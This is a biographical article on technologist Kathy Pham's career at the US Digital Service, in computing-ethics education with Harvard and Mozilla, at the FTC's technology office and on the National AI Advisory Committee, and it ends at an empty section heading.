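# Kathy Pham: from Georgia Tech and Google to federal technology policy and AI

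## From Georgia Tech and Google to the US Digital Service

Kathy Pham is an American computer scientist and product manager who has worked for technology companies, the federal government and universities. She teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School and runs Agents of Purpose, a lab she founded to study what people should still choose to do for themselves as AI becomes more capable. In May 2026, the healthcare company ReviveHealth (2026) announced her as its head of AI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists the job as current, but the Harvard Kennedy School's *Kathy Pham* describes it in the past tense.

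Product management, her main trade, means deciding what a technology should do, for whom and in what order, and coordinating the people who build it. The product manager of an online benefits form decides whether the team should repair the login page or rewrite the questions first, and has to persuade the engineers, designers and lawyers to support the decision. Civic technology is the use of software, data and design to improve public services. Public-interest technology is a broader label for technical work meant to serve the public, whether in government, a charity, a university or a company.

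Pham uses the term "civic tech" more broadly than most people do. In Don Moynihan's interview *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, she started from the idea of civic duty. She included the delivery of services such as veterans' healthcare, the technical understanding that lawmakers and regulators need, and the tools citizens use to vote or otherwise deal with their governments.

### Georgia Tech and the Imagine Cup

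Pham earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech in 2007 and a master's in 2009. According to Georgia Tech (2015), her master's focused on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. She spent a year and a half of her master's studies at Georgia Tech-Lorraine, the university's campus in France. She also holds a degree from the Metz campus of Supélec, a French engineering school.

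Biographies of Pham usually mention that she won the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's worldwide technology competition for students, and some add how many people entered. Pham and Marc Paré, a mechanical engineering undergraduate, entered as Team Curious and won one category, MashUp, in July 2009. (A mashup is a web application that combines material from other sites.) The published entry figures cover the whole competition, which also had categories for software design, robotics, photography and short film. Georgia Tech's *Imagine Cup Winners 'MashUp' UN Millennium Goals* (2009) gives about 59,000 students from 142 countries, while Chapman (2009), in *Students tackle world's woes at Microsoft Imagine Cup*, wrote of hundreds of thousands. The finals in Cairo had 444 students in 149 teams across nine categories, according to Georgia Tech's *Ga. Tech Team Receives Top Honors in 2009 Imagine Cup* (2009).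 Team Curious was the only American team to win a category.

Their entry, MDG Actors, covered the United Nations' eight Millennium Development Goals, which addressed poverty, health, education and other issues. When a user clicked on a goal, the site searched the web for news and grouped the results under narrower headings. It also identified people named in the stories and gave each name a pop-up with the person's Wikipedia page and recent Twitter posts. Georgia Tech's reports describe the program as a news aggregator, though some later accounts call it a sentiment-analysis engine, meaning software that detects emotion in text.

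### Health data at Harris, IBM and Google

Pham's first jobs were in software engineering. She worked on flight simulation at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm, and designed software for healthcare interoperability at Harris Healthcare Solutions. Interoperability is the ability of separate computer systems to exchange information and use it, and using the information is harder than exchanging it.

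Suppose a patient with a penicillin allergy arrives unconscious at a hospital other than their usual one. The usual hospital's system stores the allergy as a numeric code. The second hospital's system stores allergies as drug names in a different field and identifies patients by a different number. If the first hospital sends a scanned page, a doctor may read it in time, but the prescribing software cannot. Interoperability software matches the two patient numbers, translates the code into a vocabulary both systems share, and writes the result into the right field, so a doctor who orders penicillin gets a warning.

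At IBM, Pham was a consultant who worked with doctors to build data warehouses, which gather records from many separate systems for analysis, and to study disease trends in the data. At Google, she worked on Search, People Operations (the company's human resources department), and Google Health, a service in which people could keep their medical records. In *Kathy Pham*, a U.S. Digital Service interview about her time in government, she recalled that in her work on Google Health, the company trained her to bring together teams from different backgrounds to make health data interoperable.

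That interview is also the best account of how she left Google. In 2014, while working on Search, she went to the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing, where Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer, told her about a technology startup inside the White House. She took what she meant to be a short sabbatical from Google and stayed in government for three and a half years.

### A digital service inside the White House

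Dickerson's startup was the US Digital Service (USDS). The Obama administration created it in August 2014, after the failure of HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The site opened in October 2013, and most people who tried to enrol in its first weeks could not. Dickerson helped lead the repair that winter and then became the first head of the USDS. Nextgov's *New Website, State of the Union Guest Puts Focus on Government Digital* (2015) describes the mission as helping agencies launch digital projects smoothly and fixing troubled ones before their problems got worse.

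Pham joined the US Digital Service in late 2014, a few months after it launched, when by her count about 12 people worked there. Her biographies call her a founding product and engineering member, which is accurate if "founding" means the first small group of staff.

Pham became one of the first public faces of USDS. On 20 January 2015 she attended President Obama's State of the Union address as one of 22 guests the White House had invited to sit in Michelle Obama's box. The White House's *Meet Kathy Pham, a Guest of the First Lady* (2015) lists her duties as improving health IT, widening veterans' access to benefits and changing how government provides services to families. Hours before the speech, USDS launched its first public website and a Twitter account. Nextgov noted that the office of about 20 people had almost no public presence until that day.

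USDS deliberately kept its headquarters small. Teams inside the agencies were to do the main work, and the central office was to start those teams and find people for them. Recruits could sign up for as little as a month. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *2016 Report to Congress* (2016), staff chose projects first by what would do the most good for the most people in the greatest need, then by cost-effectiveness, and then by the chance of reusing a solution elsewhere in government.

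A project usually began with a "discovery sprint" of about two weeks, in which a team watched how a service worked and talked to the civil servants who ran it and the people who used it. The team proposed a remedy only after the sprint. Pham and Emily Tavoulareas, who co-founded the first USDS agency team, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told Moynihan that this order mattered because the technology was often the easy part. The real obstacle could be an outdated rule, a badly written contract or a muddled office procedure. The teams were small and had the backing of senior officials, and their engineers, designers and product managers worked beside agency staff and contractors. A USDS engineer could learn from a contractor who never met the agency's leaders why a system kept failing, and then tell those leaders.

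All this depended on getting technologists into government, where ordinary hiring suited them badly. A talent team recruited them and assessed both their technical skill and how they worked with other people. Pham counts this work among the things she is proudest of, though she credits Jennifer Anastasoff with leading it. Pham herself worked on recruitment, the charters that set out the terms for new agency teams, and projects for the VA and the Department of Defense. She also contributed to the Precision Medicine Initiative, a research programme on fitting treatment to a patient's genes, surroundings and habits, and to the Cancer Moonshot, an effort to speed up cancer research. The U.S. Digital Service had recruited more than 700 people in a decade by the time of its *2024 Impact Report* (2024).

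### The veterans' health application

The best documented USDS project at the VA is the online application for health care. The department already had an online form, but few people could open it. According to Good Authority's *This simple technological fix helped veterans get health benefits*, it worked only with particular versions of Internet Explorer and Adobe Acrobat. Veterans with the wrong version of Acrobat got a message to update it, but the form needed an older version. Only 8 percent of applicants used the online form.

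In November 2015 the VA launched Vets.gov, a single site meant to replace many separate websites and logins, after veterans told USDS designers they wanted one place to get things done. The new health care application followed in the summer of 2016. USDS built it with the VA's Health Eligibility Center, according to Digital Government Hub's *Introducing a new digital application for health care at VA*. It was a web form that opened in any browser, and it worked on phones and with the screen readers that blind people use.

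The U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov* reports that online applications rose from 62 a day to more than 500, with 41,000 submitted in the first 60 days. The baseline of 62 is doubtful because, according to the same document, 10 percent of the 582,000 applications in 2015 were submitted online, or about 160 a day. Even from that higher baseline, the daily number at least tripled. According to Good Authority, applicants who used the paper form waited an average of 137 days, while half of those who used the new form learned within ten minutes whether they were eligible.

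The VA's digital team also cut the time between software releases from 90 days to one week, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services through Vets.gov*, and later received more than 600,000 online applications for health care and education benefits combined.

MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported from internal emails supplied by a whistleblower that VA health officials ordered the form's release on 30 June without training, or even telling, most of the enrolment specialists who would handle the applications. Technical faults then left tens of thousands of applications lost or locked. According to one set of emails, the share still lost or locked in early November was as high as 65 percent. The same emails show that White House officials, including a USDS member, questioned the plan beforehand, so the blame does not fall only on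 the digital team. There is good evidence that the new form removed a barrier to applying. But the USDS figures count forms submitted, not veterans enrolled, so it is much less certain how many more veterans got care because of it.

It is also unclear how much of this was Pham's work. She said of her time at USDS that she was proud of "laying the foundation for the work that later became critical healthcare work", a modest claim that does not mention the form. ReviveHealth went further when it hired her, crediting her with helping to spearhead interoperability projects at the VA, which would mean moving records between systems rather than building an application form. Others are more directly linked to the reforms. Tavoulareas helped found the VA team, and Statecraft's *How to Salvage the VA* credits Marina Nitze, who worked at the department, with technical changes that helped millions of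 veterans get its health care. Pham most likely contributed to the early groundwork and the hiring.

### Departure, return and an oral history

Pham left USDS in March 2018 and moved to Boston to teach at Harvard and work with Mozilla on the ethics of computing. She explained the move by saying that technology companies had built tools that people were using in ways nobody intended, and that many engineers, "including myself, did not think about these issues".

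She later returned to the US Digital Service. In April 2021, Civic Science Fellows' *Kathy Pham featured in U.S. Digital Services’ series highlighting “boomerang” USDSers* (2021) announced her blog post about going back, and Georgia Tech's *Kathy Pham* lists her as a USDS Digital Service Expert alongside her role at the Federal Trade Commission. Her return explains why her biographies say she served under three presidents. Her first stint covered the end of the Obama administration and the start of Trump's first term, and her second was under Biden.

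By then she and Tavoulareas were already collecting their former colleagues' memories for an oral history. They worked on it for six years and released it in June 2025 as *United States Digital Service Origins*. According to the Berkman Klein Center, it includes nearly 50 interviews, with complete transcripts and a detailed timeline. Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025) describes the archive as covering 2009 to 2015 and also containing biographies and a thematic analysis of the lessons.

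The interviews trace the groundwork for USDS to years before HealthCare.gov crashed, while the usual story is that the White House turned the team that rescued the site into an agency. *The Story of the United States Digital Service*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where Pham launched the project, describes a wider movement to modernise government that was under way well before 2013. Pham told Moynihan that the movement's sources included Code for America, a non-profit that brings technologists into public service, and Britain's government digital service. USDS also worked in partnership with 18F, a digital team elsewhere in the federal government. On this account, the crash gave people who already had a plan the political backing to carry it out. The crash still mattered a great deal, and Digital Government Hub calls the rescue's role in the launch pivotal.

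Pham's lessons are mostly about institutions. She concluded from HealthCare.gov that policy and technology are "entangled", since a law that promises people insurance delivers nothing if the website fails. She also argues for putting a few highly skilled people inside a large agency, as long as they collectively understand design and procurement as well as code. Tavoulareas says more bluntly that technology is neither the problem nor the solution, and that nothing really changes until somebody deals with the conditions that caused the trouble. Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, similarly said in her interview for the archive that people had wrongly thought "we were saying technology will fix it."

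The archive has an obvious bias because two early members of USDS interviewed the people who conceived, launched and shaped the service. It is a strong source on what the founders intended and how they remember working, but a weaker one on how well their method performed. An enrolment clerk at the VA in the summer of 2016 might have described the results differently.

### From US Digital Service to US DOGE Service

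On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump renamed USDS the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive associated with Elon Musk. In Tavoulareas's summary for Moynihan, the executive orders gave the renamed unit three stated aims: to increase efficiency, cut spending and modernise government software. Only the last overlapped with the old mission. The purpose of USDS had been to improve services through technology, whereas the orders made the "quality and efficiency" of the government's software and IT systems a goal in itself.

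The unit also moved out from under the federal chief information officer and became a separate component of the president's office. Tavoulareas pointed out that some USDS staff had wanted this during Obama's second term. She acknowledged that both versions of the unit started from the premise that government was failing to deliver what it promised the public, but they differed on how to fix this. She saw the new leadership prioritizing engineers in its hiring, whereas USDS had treated designers and product managers as essential.

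Many USDS staff had expected DOGE to come to them. In *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service*, one former employee told Scripps News that working with USDS would have been smart because of its history with the agencies. Dickerson, however, told Bravender (2025), in *He launched what's now DOGE. He didn't see Musk coming*, that Musk's arrival in his old office came "out of left field". Moynihan wrote that DOGE destroyed the government's capacity to act, broke laws and hurt the public. In his 2026 introduction to Vinton's *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, he wrote that DOGE had purged civic technologists from public service, and that its Musk era had formally ended on 4 July without a final report.

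In Moynihan's interview, Tavoulareas compared the two services, but Pham was more guarded and offered no comparison of her own. She said that many of the government's most talented technologists "have left or been forced to leave", and that state and local governments had given some of them somewhere to go. She advised anyone who still wanted to do this work to look for another route when one closes, whether in local government, a non-profit, a think tank or a company that does business with the state.

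## Ethics in computer science at Harvard and Mozilla

In 2017, Pham became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. She began working on a problem in computer science education, which is that students learn to make programs fast and correct but can graduate without having to consider whom those programs might hurt.

One of her examples is Facebook in Myanmar, where some people had little internet access but did have Facebook. Georgia Tech's *Ethics in Tech* recounts that hateful anti-Muslim posts appeared on the platform before and after the state-led violence of 2017 that displaced 700,000 Rohingya Muslims, and that critics later faulted Facebook for reacting slowly. In Pham's view, the company did not fully understand the community using its product. Such problems could arise without a programming error, because the software let people post and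 share as its engineers intended.

### What a computer science degree should require

Pham set out her remedy in *Want to fix big tech?*, published in the business magazine Fast Company on 28 May 2019 (Pham, 2019). She began with a question people in technology companies ask each other, "Are you Eng or Non-Eng?" She argued that companies sort their staff into engineers and everybody else, both in their hiring databases and in the way their leaders talk, and that an engineer's opinion comes to outweigh that of a designer or someone trained in the humanities. This ranking then affects the products, and computer scientists now write the code that selects people's news, determines who gets a mortgage and sets the price of insurance.

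According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Want to fix big tech?* (2019), Pham argued that people learning to code should also learn about ethics, the humanities and equity, which might better prepare them to predict the unintended consequences of their work. She asked universities to treat computer science and social science "as compatible, and not mutually exclusive".

If the problem at technology companies is that engineers outrank everyone else, giving engineers a broader education will not change that. Pham's time in government suggests another remedy, since USDS treated designers and product managers as essential and had them work beside engineers. Others thought the computing degree needed a bigger change than she proposed. Zona-M's *Yes computing belongs within social sciences but* (2020) quotes Randy Connolly's argument that computing's social ills "will not go away simply by integrating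 ethics instruction" into courses. Connolly wanted computing programmes to give up the engineering model and draw on the theories and methods of social science.

### The Ethical Tech Working Group

Pham founded the Ethical Tech Working Group at the Berkman Klein Center in 2017 with Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research. Green and Pham (2021) wrote in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue of the Journal of Social Computing, that the group met every week and began each meeting with everyone saying what was on their mind about ethics and technology. The discussions drew on computer science, law, philosophy, history, art, divinity and other fields, and people often interrupted speakers to ask what they meant by a word. A word like "fairness" can cause misunderstanding because a computer scientist may mean that a program makes mistakes equally often for two groups, while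 a lawyer may mean that anyone it turns down can appeal.

The group also held a public event of short talks in April 2018, Berkman Klein Center's *Honoring All Expertise*, where Pham and Gray spoke alongside a designer, a political scientist and several lawyers. A year later it brought engineers to Harvard to discuss a possible industry standard for socially responsible technology, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Takeaways from the Ethical Tech Industry Workshop* (2019). Some members carried on as the Ethical Tech Collective, a network of experts from companies, government and universities. The group's most substantial product is the special issue, whose contributors had all regularly attended the group's meetings between 2017 and 2020.

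### AI in the loop

In 2018 Pham joined Assembly, a programme run by the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The lab's *Inside the R&D of AI ethics* describes how technologists, business people and academics split into small teams, chose their own projects and presented them to an advisory board after 12 weeks. The other members of Pham's team, ai-in-the-loop, were Jonnie Penn, who was studying the history of AI; David Colby Reed, who ran a design practice; and Matt Taylor, a software engineer and activist.

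The name reverses the common phrase "human in the loop", which refers to a person who gives an AI system information or checks its decisions before they take effect. Suppose a city's housing department wants to find flats with broken heating. It trains a model on past inspections to rank buildings by risk, and an inspector approves the list. The inspector can catch mistakes, but the department has already decided what counts as a problem and which records to use. A building whose tenants are too afraid of eviction to complain will probably rank low.

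With AI in the loop, the work starts with a tenants' association that already collects complaints and decides which landlords to confront. The tenants might use AI to translate messages or to find that forty complaints concern buildings with the same owner. They decide what the software does and can drop it if it doesn't help.

The original project was more political than later descriptions of it. On its website, the ai-in-the-loop team proposed putting AI into "human systems driven forward by those most impacted by systemic oppression". The Harvard Kennedy School now describes the idea as a question of how AI can fit into people's lives, a description closer to Pham's later work on human agency. The team offered training in two sessions. In the first, technologists learned how to build trust with activists, while the activists learned how AI works and what it may do to the economy. In the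 second, both groups planned projects together. The website describes no finished tool, so the project's main legacy is probably the question of how AI can fit into people's lives.

### Mozilla's Responsible Computer Science Challenge

Pham's largest attempt to change computing degrees began in October 2018, when Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge with three philanthropies founded by people who had grown rich in technology: Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science* promised up to $3.5 million in prizes. Nazerian (2018), in *New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms*, reported that 35 technology leaders supported it, including senior people at Instagram, Microsoft and Lyft.

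"Co-leader" is a safer description of Pham's role in the Challenge than "founder." Her Harvard Kennedy School biography credits her with founding it, but Mozilla's announcements at the time called her its co-leader, alongside Yoav Schlesinger of Omidyar Network, and traced its origins to a lab at Omidyar.

The organisers wanted ethics inside the courses that computer science students already took. Paula Goldman of Omidyar Network argued that an optional class teaches students to see ethics as an afterthought. Pham wanted ethics to be as central to the degree as algorithms or networking. In the first stage, winners received up to $150,000 each to develop and test an idea. A second stage offered up to $200,000 for each of the most promising ideas, to help spread them.

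The first 17 winners shared $2.4 million, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*. Nineteen judges chose them in April 2019. The winners came from 13 states, and their computer science programmes had between 87 and 3,650 students. Harvard put philosophers into computer science courses. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, set up "red teams" to look for ways a student's project could harm society. At the University of Utah, students learning about the algorithms behind bitcoin mining were also to study how much energy mining used. By 2021 the Mozilla Foundation put the total at $3.5 million for 19 colleges. The count of 19 probably includes Haverford and Brown, whose staff shared the Utah project.

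Georgia Tech, where Pham had studied, used role-playing. Georgia Tech's *Ellen Zegura Receives Mozilla Grant to Teach Social Responsibility in Computing* describes two games that Zegura, a computer science professor, planned with her $150,000 grant. In one, students play people at a company who are building a new technology, such as facial recognition, and discuss its ethics. In the other, they play residents who would have to live with a technology such as self-driving cars, and hold a community meeting about whether to allow it. Her team later built scenarios about self-driving buses and about using AI to assess university applicants. Each came with background documents and talking points so that students could argue a position without being experts. The team also wrote training materials so that teaching assistants could run the games in other courses.

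### The Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook

In 2021 the grantees published what they had learned as the Mozilla Foundation's *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook*, which Pham edited with Atri Rudra, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. The playbook loosely defines responsible computing as taking society into account when designing technology, and adds that failing to do so can cause harm even when nobody intends it.

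The playbook had 32 authors and contributors and 20 sections, each with questions, checklists and case studies. Much of it deals with the practicalities of changing a degree, such as choosing which courses to alter, meeting accreditation rules and making sure the extra work counts towards a lecturer's tenure. One recurring recommendation is "spiralling", or returning to ethics throughout the degree. Rudra's university had planned for first-year students to discuss ethics in a seminar on how the internet works, second-years to design algorithms for real problems, third-years to study the ethics of machine learning, and final-year students to apply all of it to a project. Pham and Rudra called the playbook a starting point and acknowledged that all its authors worked in the United States.

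### The programme by 2026

The Challenge continued after its first round of funding and Pham's time as co-leader ended. It expanded to Kenya and India from 2022, with up to $1.2 million for universities there, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. It later expanded to South Africa. Mozilla dropped "Science" from the name in 2023 to bring in fields such as law and design. It chose 15 more American projects that year and nine universities for a third American group in 2026.

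The current grants, which the Mellon Foundation helps fund, are worth up to $125,000 over two years. The original principle is now a rule, and Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* excludes universities that propose only a separate ethics course.

Mozilla's figures conflict on how many students the programme has reached. In its 2022 review, the Mozilla Foundation counted more than 15,000 students across all the first projects, yet credited Berkeley alone with 20,000. A year later, the foundation's *Introducing the 2023 US Responsible Computing Challenge judges* put the total at over 50,000. Mozilla's current page for the programme gives 26,385 for the first American group and 64,211 for all countries and years. Even the lowest figure is large for $3.5 million, but all of them include students who took a course regardless of what they learned.

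### Does the teaching work?

There is much less evidence on how the courses affected students. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from teaching professional codes of conduct and risk management. That makes results harder to measure, because it is easier to test whether students know a code than whether they will foresee harm in a product they build five years later.

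The most informative result in Mozilla's 2022 review comes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where researchers taught first-year students about data collection, bias and privacy. All the students covered the same basic material, but one group also held discussions among themselves throughout the course. The students recognised that technology puts some people at greater risk because of their race or gender and, to a lesser extent, their age, but they struggled to work out who was responsible for those risks and what to do about them. Over the longer term, they tended to remember and apply the ethics closest to their own identity.

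This is a mixed result for Pham's argument. The students could see harm, the first thing she wanted from them, but they had trouble acting on it. Since both groups studied ethics, the comparison tests the value of discussion and cannot show how either group differed from students who had no ethics teaching. Mozilla gives no effect sizes, and its review includes no results on what graduates did once they had jobs.

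Other grantees, at the University of Colorado, Boulder, found that computing lecturers generally liked the idea of including ethics but needed support from their institutions to do it. In *Escaping Flatland*, Seny Kamara, a computer scientist at Brown who worked on the Utah project, described a successful class of his own that contained almost no computer science. He gave much of the credit to Brown's open curriculum, because many of his students had already spent years taking subjects such as anthropology, philosophy and theatre. This is one teacher's impression of one class, but if he is right, it supports Pham's call to change the whole degree more than it supports adding ethics exercises to programming courses.

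### Teaching product managers and backing start-ups

At the Harvard Kennedy School, Pham created Product Management and Society, a course that teaches technologists, policymakers and founders how to build technology, manage a product and research its users. She told the Georgia Tech Alumni Association that she adds wider questions to every class. "We weave gender, race, justice, and equality into basic concepts", she said. When students plan user research, she asks whether they are going into the community, and to which parts of it. She also asks whether their tool will spread existing problems.

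These questions can change a product early. A team designing a benefits app might interview only people who answer an online advertisement, and so miss people without reliable internet. If someone asks which part of the community is missing, the team may discover that it also needs a telephone line.

Pham also co-founded Mozilla Builders, an incubator for new ventures in responsible technology, in 2020. Mozilla later relaunched Builders and held a one-day competition for people developing trustworthy AI products.

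### Can ethics training change a company?

Ben Green, a regular at the Working Group, criticized this work in *Technology Ethics in Action*, which he edited. In his opening article, he described the Responsible Computer Science Challenge as part of the rise of "tech ethics" and argued that such efforts have serious limits. Pham lists herself as associate editor, and she and Green both signed the editorial.

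Green argued that ethical principles are too vague to guide decisions and that the boards meant to uphold them usually cannot stop a project. Teaching tends to focus on the choices of individual engineers, who have little power over strategy. Executives can hide a project's full purpose from them, and those who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. The harm may come from the business model, as when a company makes money by collecting as much personal data as it can. The company can then use ethics to deflect criticism and avoid regulation, which Green and others call "ethics-washing".

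His most telling example was from Google, where Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. Google fired them after objecting to a paper they had written with others about the harms of large language models. Gebru and Mitchell did not need more ethics training. They knew how to identify the risks and it was their job to do so, but the subject was central to Google's business.

Pham argues that responsibility belongs in the daily work of the people who make products. She made the case to software engineers in a 2018 talk, *Ethics in Computing, from Academia to Industry*, and to product managers the following year, and she later proposed assigning this responsibility to particular employees. When the playbook came out, she said that it was not enough to think about ethics after a design had done harm. Amruth Kumar, a professor who worked on the 2023 guidelines for computer science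 degrees, gave a practical reason in IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024). He argued that in a company with 200 programmers, problems are more likely to get attention if all the programmers are looking for them than if one chief ethics officer arrives at the end.

Which of them is right depends on why the harm happens. If a team has overlooked something that is cheap to fix, Pham's approach should work well. The veterans' health application that only opened with the right version of Acrobat was a failure of this kind, and nobody profited from it. If the harmful feature makes the money, a product manager can raise the problem but usually cannot overrule the executives. Facebook's failure in Myanmar probably had both causes. People who knew the country might have spotted the danger sooner, but acting on their warnings could have meant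 spending more on moderation or accepting slower growth.

Green accepted that better design can help, but credited the biggest improvements to collective pressure from activists, journalists, scholars and technology workers. Law is not a simple alternative either. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who also contributed to the issue, argued that the law had helped create the industry's ethical crises. Pham conceded part of the case against her own approach in the editorial she signed with Green, warning that ethics may have "significant shortcomings as an organizing principle for reform" and calling for more attention to how society governs technology after it has been designed.

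## The Federal Trade Commission and the National AI Advisory Committee

In October 2021 Pham became deputy chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. Her projects at Harvard and Mozilla had depended on persuading universities and engineers, whereas the FTC can sue technology companies and force them to change their products.

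### What the FTC can do

The agency's main legal tool is a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress wrote that phrase long before the internet, and it covers almost any product. The FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* describes a company that claimed its heating pad could cure rheumatism. An app that promises to delete users' photos but keeps them breaks the same rule.

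FTC staff investigate companies, and if they think one has broken the law, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a complaint. Many companies settle by accepting an order that sets out what they must do. Nguyen (2024) described some of these orders in *The Great Doing*, a speech she gave as the FTC's chief technologist. The agency alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

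The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which made a photo app, misled people about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC's order required the company to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep most of what it had gained from them.

The FTC can also require companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing, under a power known as 6(b). In January 2024 it used this power to ask Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about the investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.

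But the agency does not always win. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* notes that the FTC failed to stop Meta, Facebook's owner, from buying the virtual reality company Within.

### Why lawyers need technologists

Lawyers and economists do most of the FTC's work, and they cannot see some of what they investigate. In its case against GoodRx, a digital health company, the FTC alleged that it had shared users' health data with third parties for advertising through tracking pixels. A tracking pixel is a tiny image or piece of code on a web page that reports a visitor's activity to another company. A lawyer can read the privacy policy and look at the page without noticing anything wrong, but an engineer can record what the page sends, and to whom, and compare that with the company's promises.

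Technologists also help write the remedy. An order to "improve security" would be hard to enforce, so the FTC has required some companies to adopt login checks that resist phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over a password. In the talk *FTC, Privacy, and You*, Colnago (2024), one of the agency's technology advisers, said that technical experts help its attorneys understand the systems they are examining.

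Another reason for the FTC to have in-house experts is independence. Tejas Narechania, who directs a law and technology centre at Berkeley, told Popular Science that they let the agency use its own knowledge "rather than relying on the very entities it's supposed to be scrutinizing".

Nguyen wanted her team to focus most on how companies make their money. She argued that privacy notices had failed because they leave users to manage a problem that the business model creates. Her argument is close to Ben Green's criticism of ethics training, but the FTC, unlike ethics training, can forbid a profitable practice.

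### Pham and the Office of Technology

The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Congratulates Kathy Pham on Federal Trade Commission Deputy Chief Technology Role* (2021) marked her appointment in late October. Nguyen, who had also worked at the US Digital Service, became acting chief technologist the same month. Harvard Kennedy School gives Pham's full title as deputy chief technology officer of product and engineering and says she was the first to hold it. According to Georgia Tech, she kept her roles at Mozilla, USDS and Harvard, so she may not have worked at the FTC full-time.

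Her biographies describe the FTC's mission but not her duties. The best guide to those is the work of the agency's technologists in those years, who advised on investigations, briefed the commissioners on data security and wrote public guidance on subjects such as a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. "Product and engineering" probably meant helping staff understand how companies design and build products, and recruiting others who could help them.

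The agency's best-known cases should not be credited to Pham, because the FTC completed the Everalbum settlement in May 2021, before she arrived, and announced the Rite Aid ban in December 2023, after she had left. Credit for reports requires the same caution. In June 2022 the agency sent Congress a study of whether AI could combat online harms, and Khan (2022), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, named Michael Atleson as the study's main author.

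Pham told All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, that her career had included "building the first Office of Technology at the FTC". The commissioners approved the office by four votes to none, and it opened on 17 February 2023 (White House, 2023). The FTC named Nguyen as its head in the announcement, and credits her with launching it in her agency biography.

Pham left in 2023 for her next government post, and it is unclear whether she was still at the agency when the office opened. Her claim is still plausible, since the technology team grew during the sixteen months between her appointment and the launch. Khan said in 2022 that she was "thrilled" to have built a group of technologists and researchers who specialised in AI. In the launch post, Nguyen thanked unnamed "current and alumni FTC technologists" for laying the foundations. Pham most likely helped build the team that became the office,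 with Nguyen leading the work.

The FTC already had technologists in a research office and in its privacy and competition divisions before the new office opened. The new office brought more of that expertise together under the chief technologist. Nguyen planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double the number of technologists at the agency.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Pham's next post, on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), had no enforcement powers. Congress provided for the committee in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as a group of outside experts to advise the president and the national AI office. At an event held by Brookings (2023), a Washington think tank, the host said the committee's tasks included reviewing America's competitiveness in AI.

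The Commerce Department chose the committee's first 27 members in spring 2022, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the department's technical standards agency, gave the committee administrative support. Members serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row, according to the department.

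Many members worked for organisations with a direct interest in AI policy. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair. Other members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a trade union official, several professors and the head of Data & Society, a research institute often critical of technology companies. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, was also a member. She had helped start Mozilla's computer science challenge while at Omidyar Network.

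The committee could only give advice. It could not write rules, fund programmes or issue fines, and agencies were free to ignore its recommendations.

### What an executive director does

Pham was appointed NAIAC's first executive director in 2023, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Members debate and vote on the committee's recommendations, while an executive director normally organises meetings, keeps the working groups on schedule, gets drafts finished and deals with the agencies that might use the advice. Pham later described her part as "pulling together so many of these different groups". The recommendations are weak evidence of her own opinions because the members decided on them.

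She has also been a member of the generative AI task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to her speaker biography for FWD50, a conference on digital government.

NAIAC published its *Year 1 Report* (2023) in May. In the opening letter to the president, it observed that AI had come to dominate public discussion in the year since the committee's launch. The committee issued a recommendation on emerging economies in August and a batch of shorter papers in October, listed by title in NAIAC (2025). One dealt with how the government buys AI, another with institutions to support safer AI systems, and a third, *Generative AI Away from the Frontier*, with systems less advanced than the newest models.

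Another October paper recommended that agencies apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with "a rights-respecting approach". NIST had published the framework that January as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a state agency wants software to pick out benefit claims that might be fraudulent. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the system. Under "map", it identifies whom the system could affect and how. It then measures how often the software flags honest claimants, and whether this happens to some groups more than others. To manage the risk, it might require a caseworker to review each flagged claim before stopping a payment. A concern for rights also means asking whether claimants know that software flagged them and have a way to appeal, since an agency could do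 all of these steps well without ensuring either.

Pham held the job for less than a year, and the October papers came out around the time she left. She may have helped prepare them, but the published list does not show who did the staff work.

### What became of the advice

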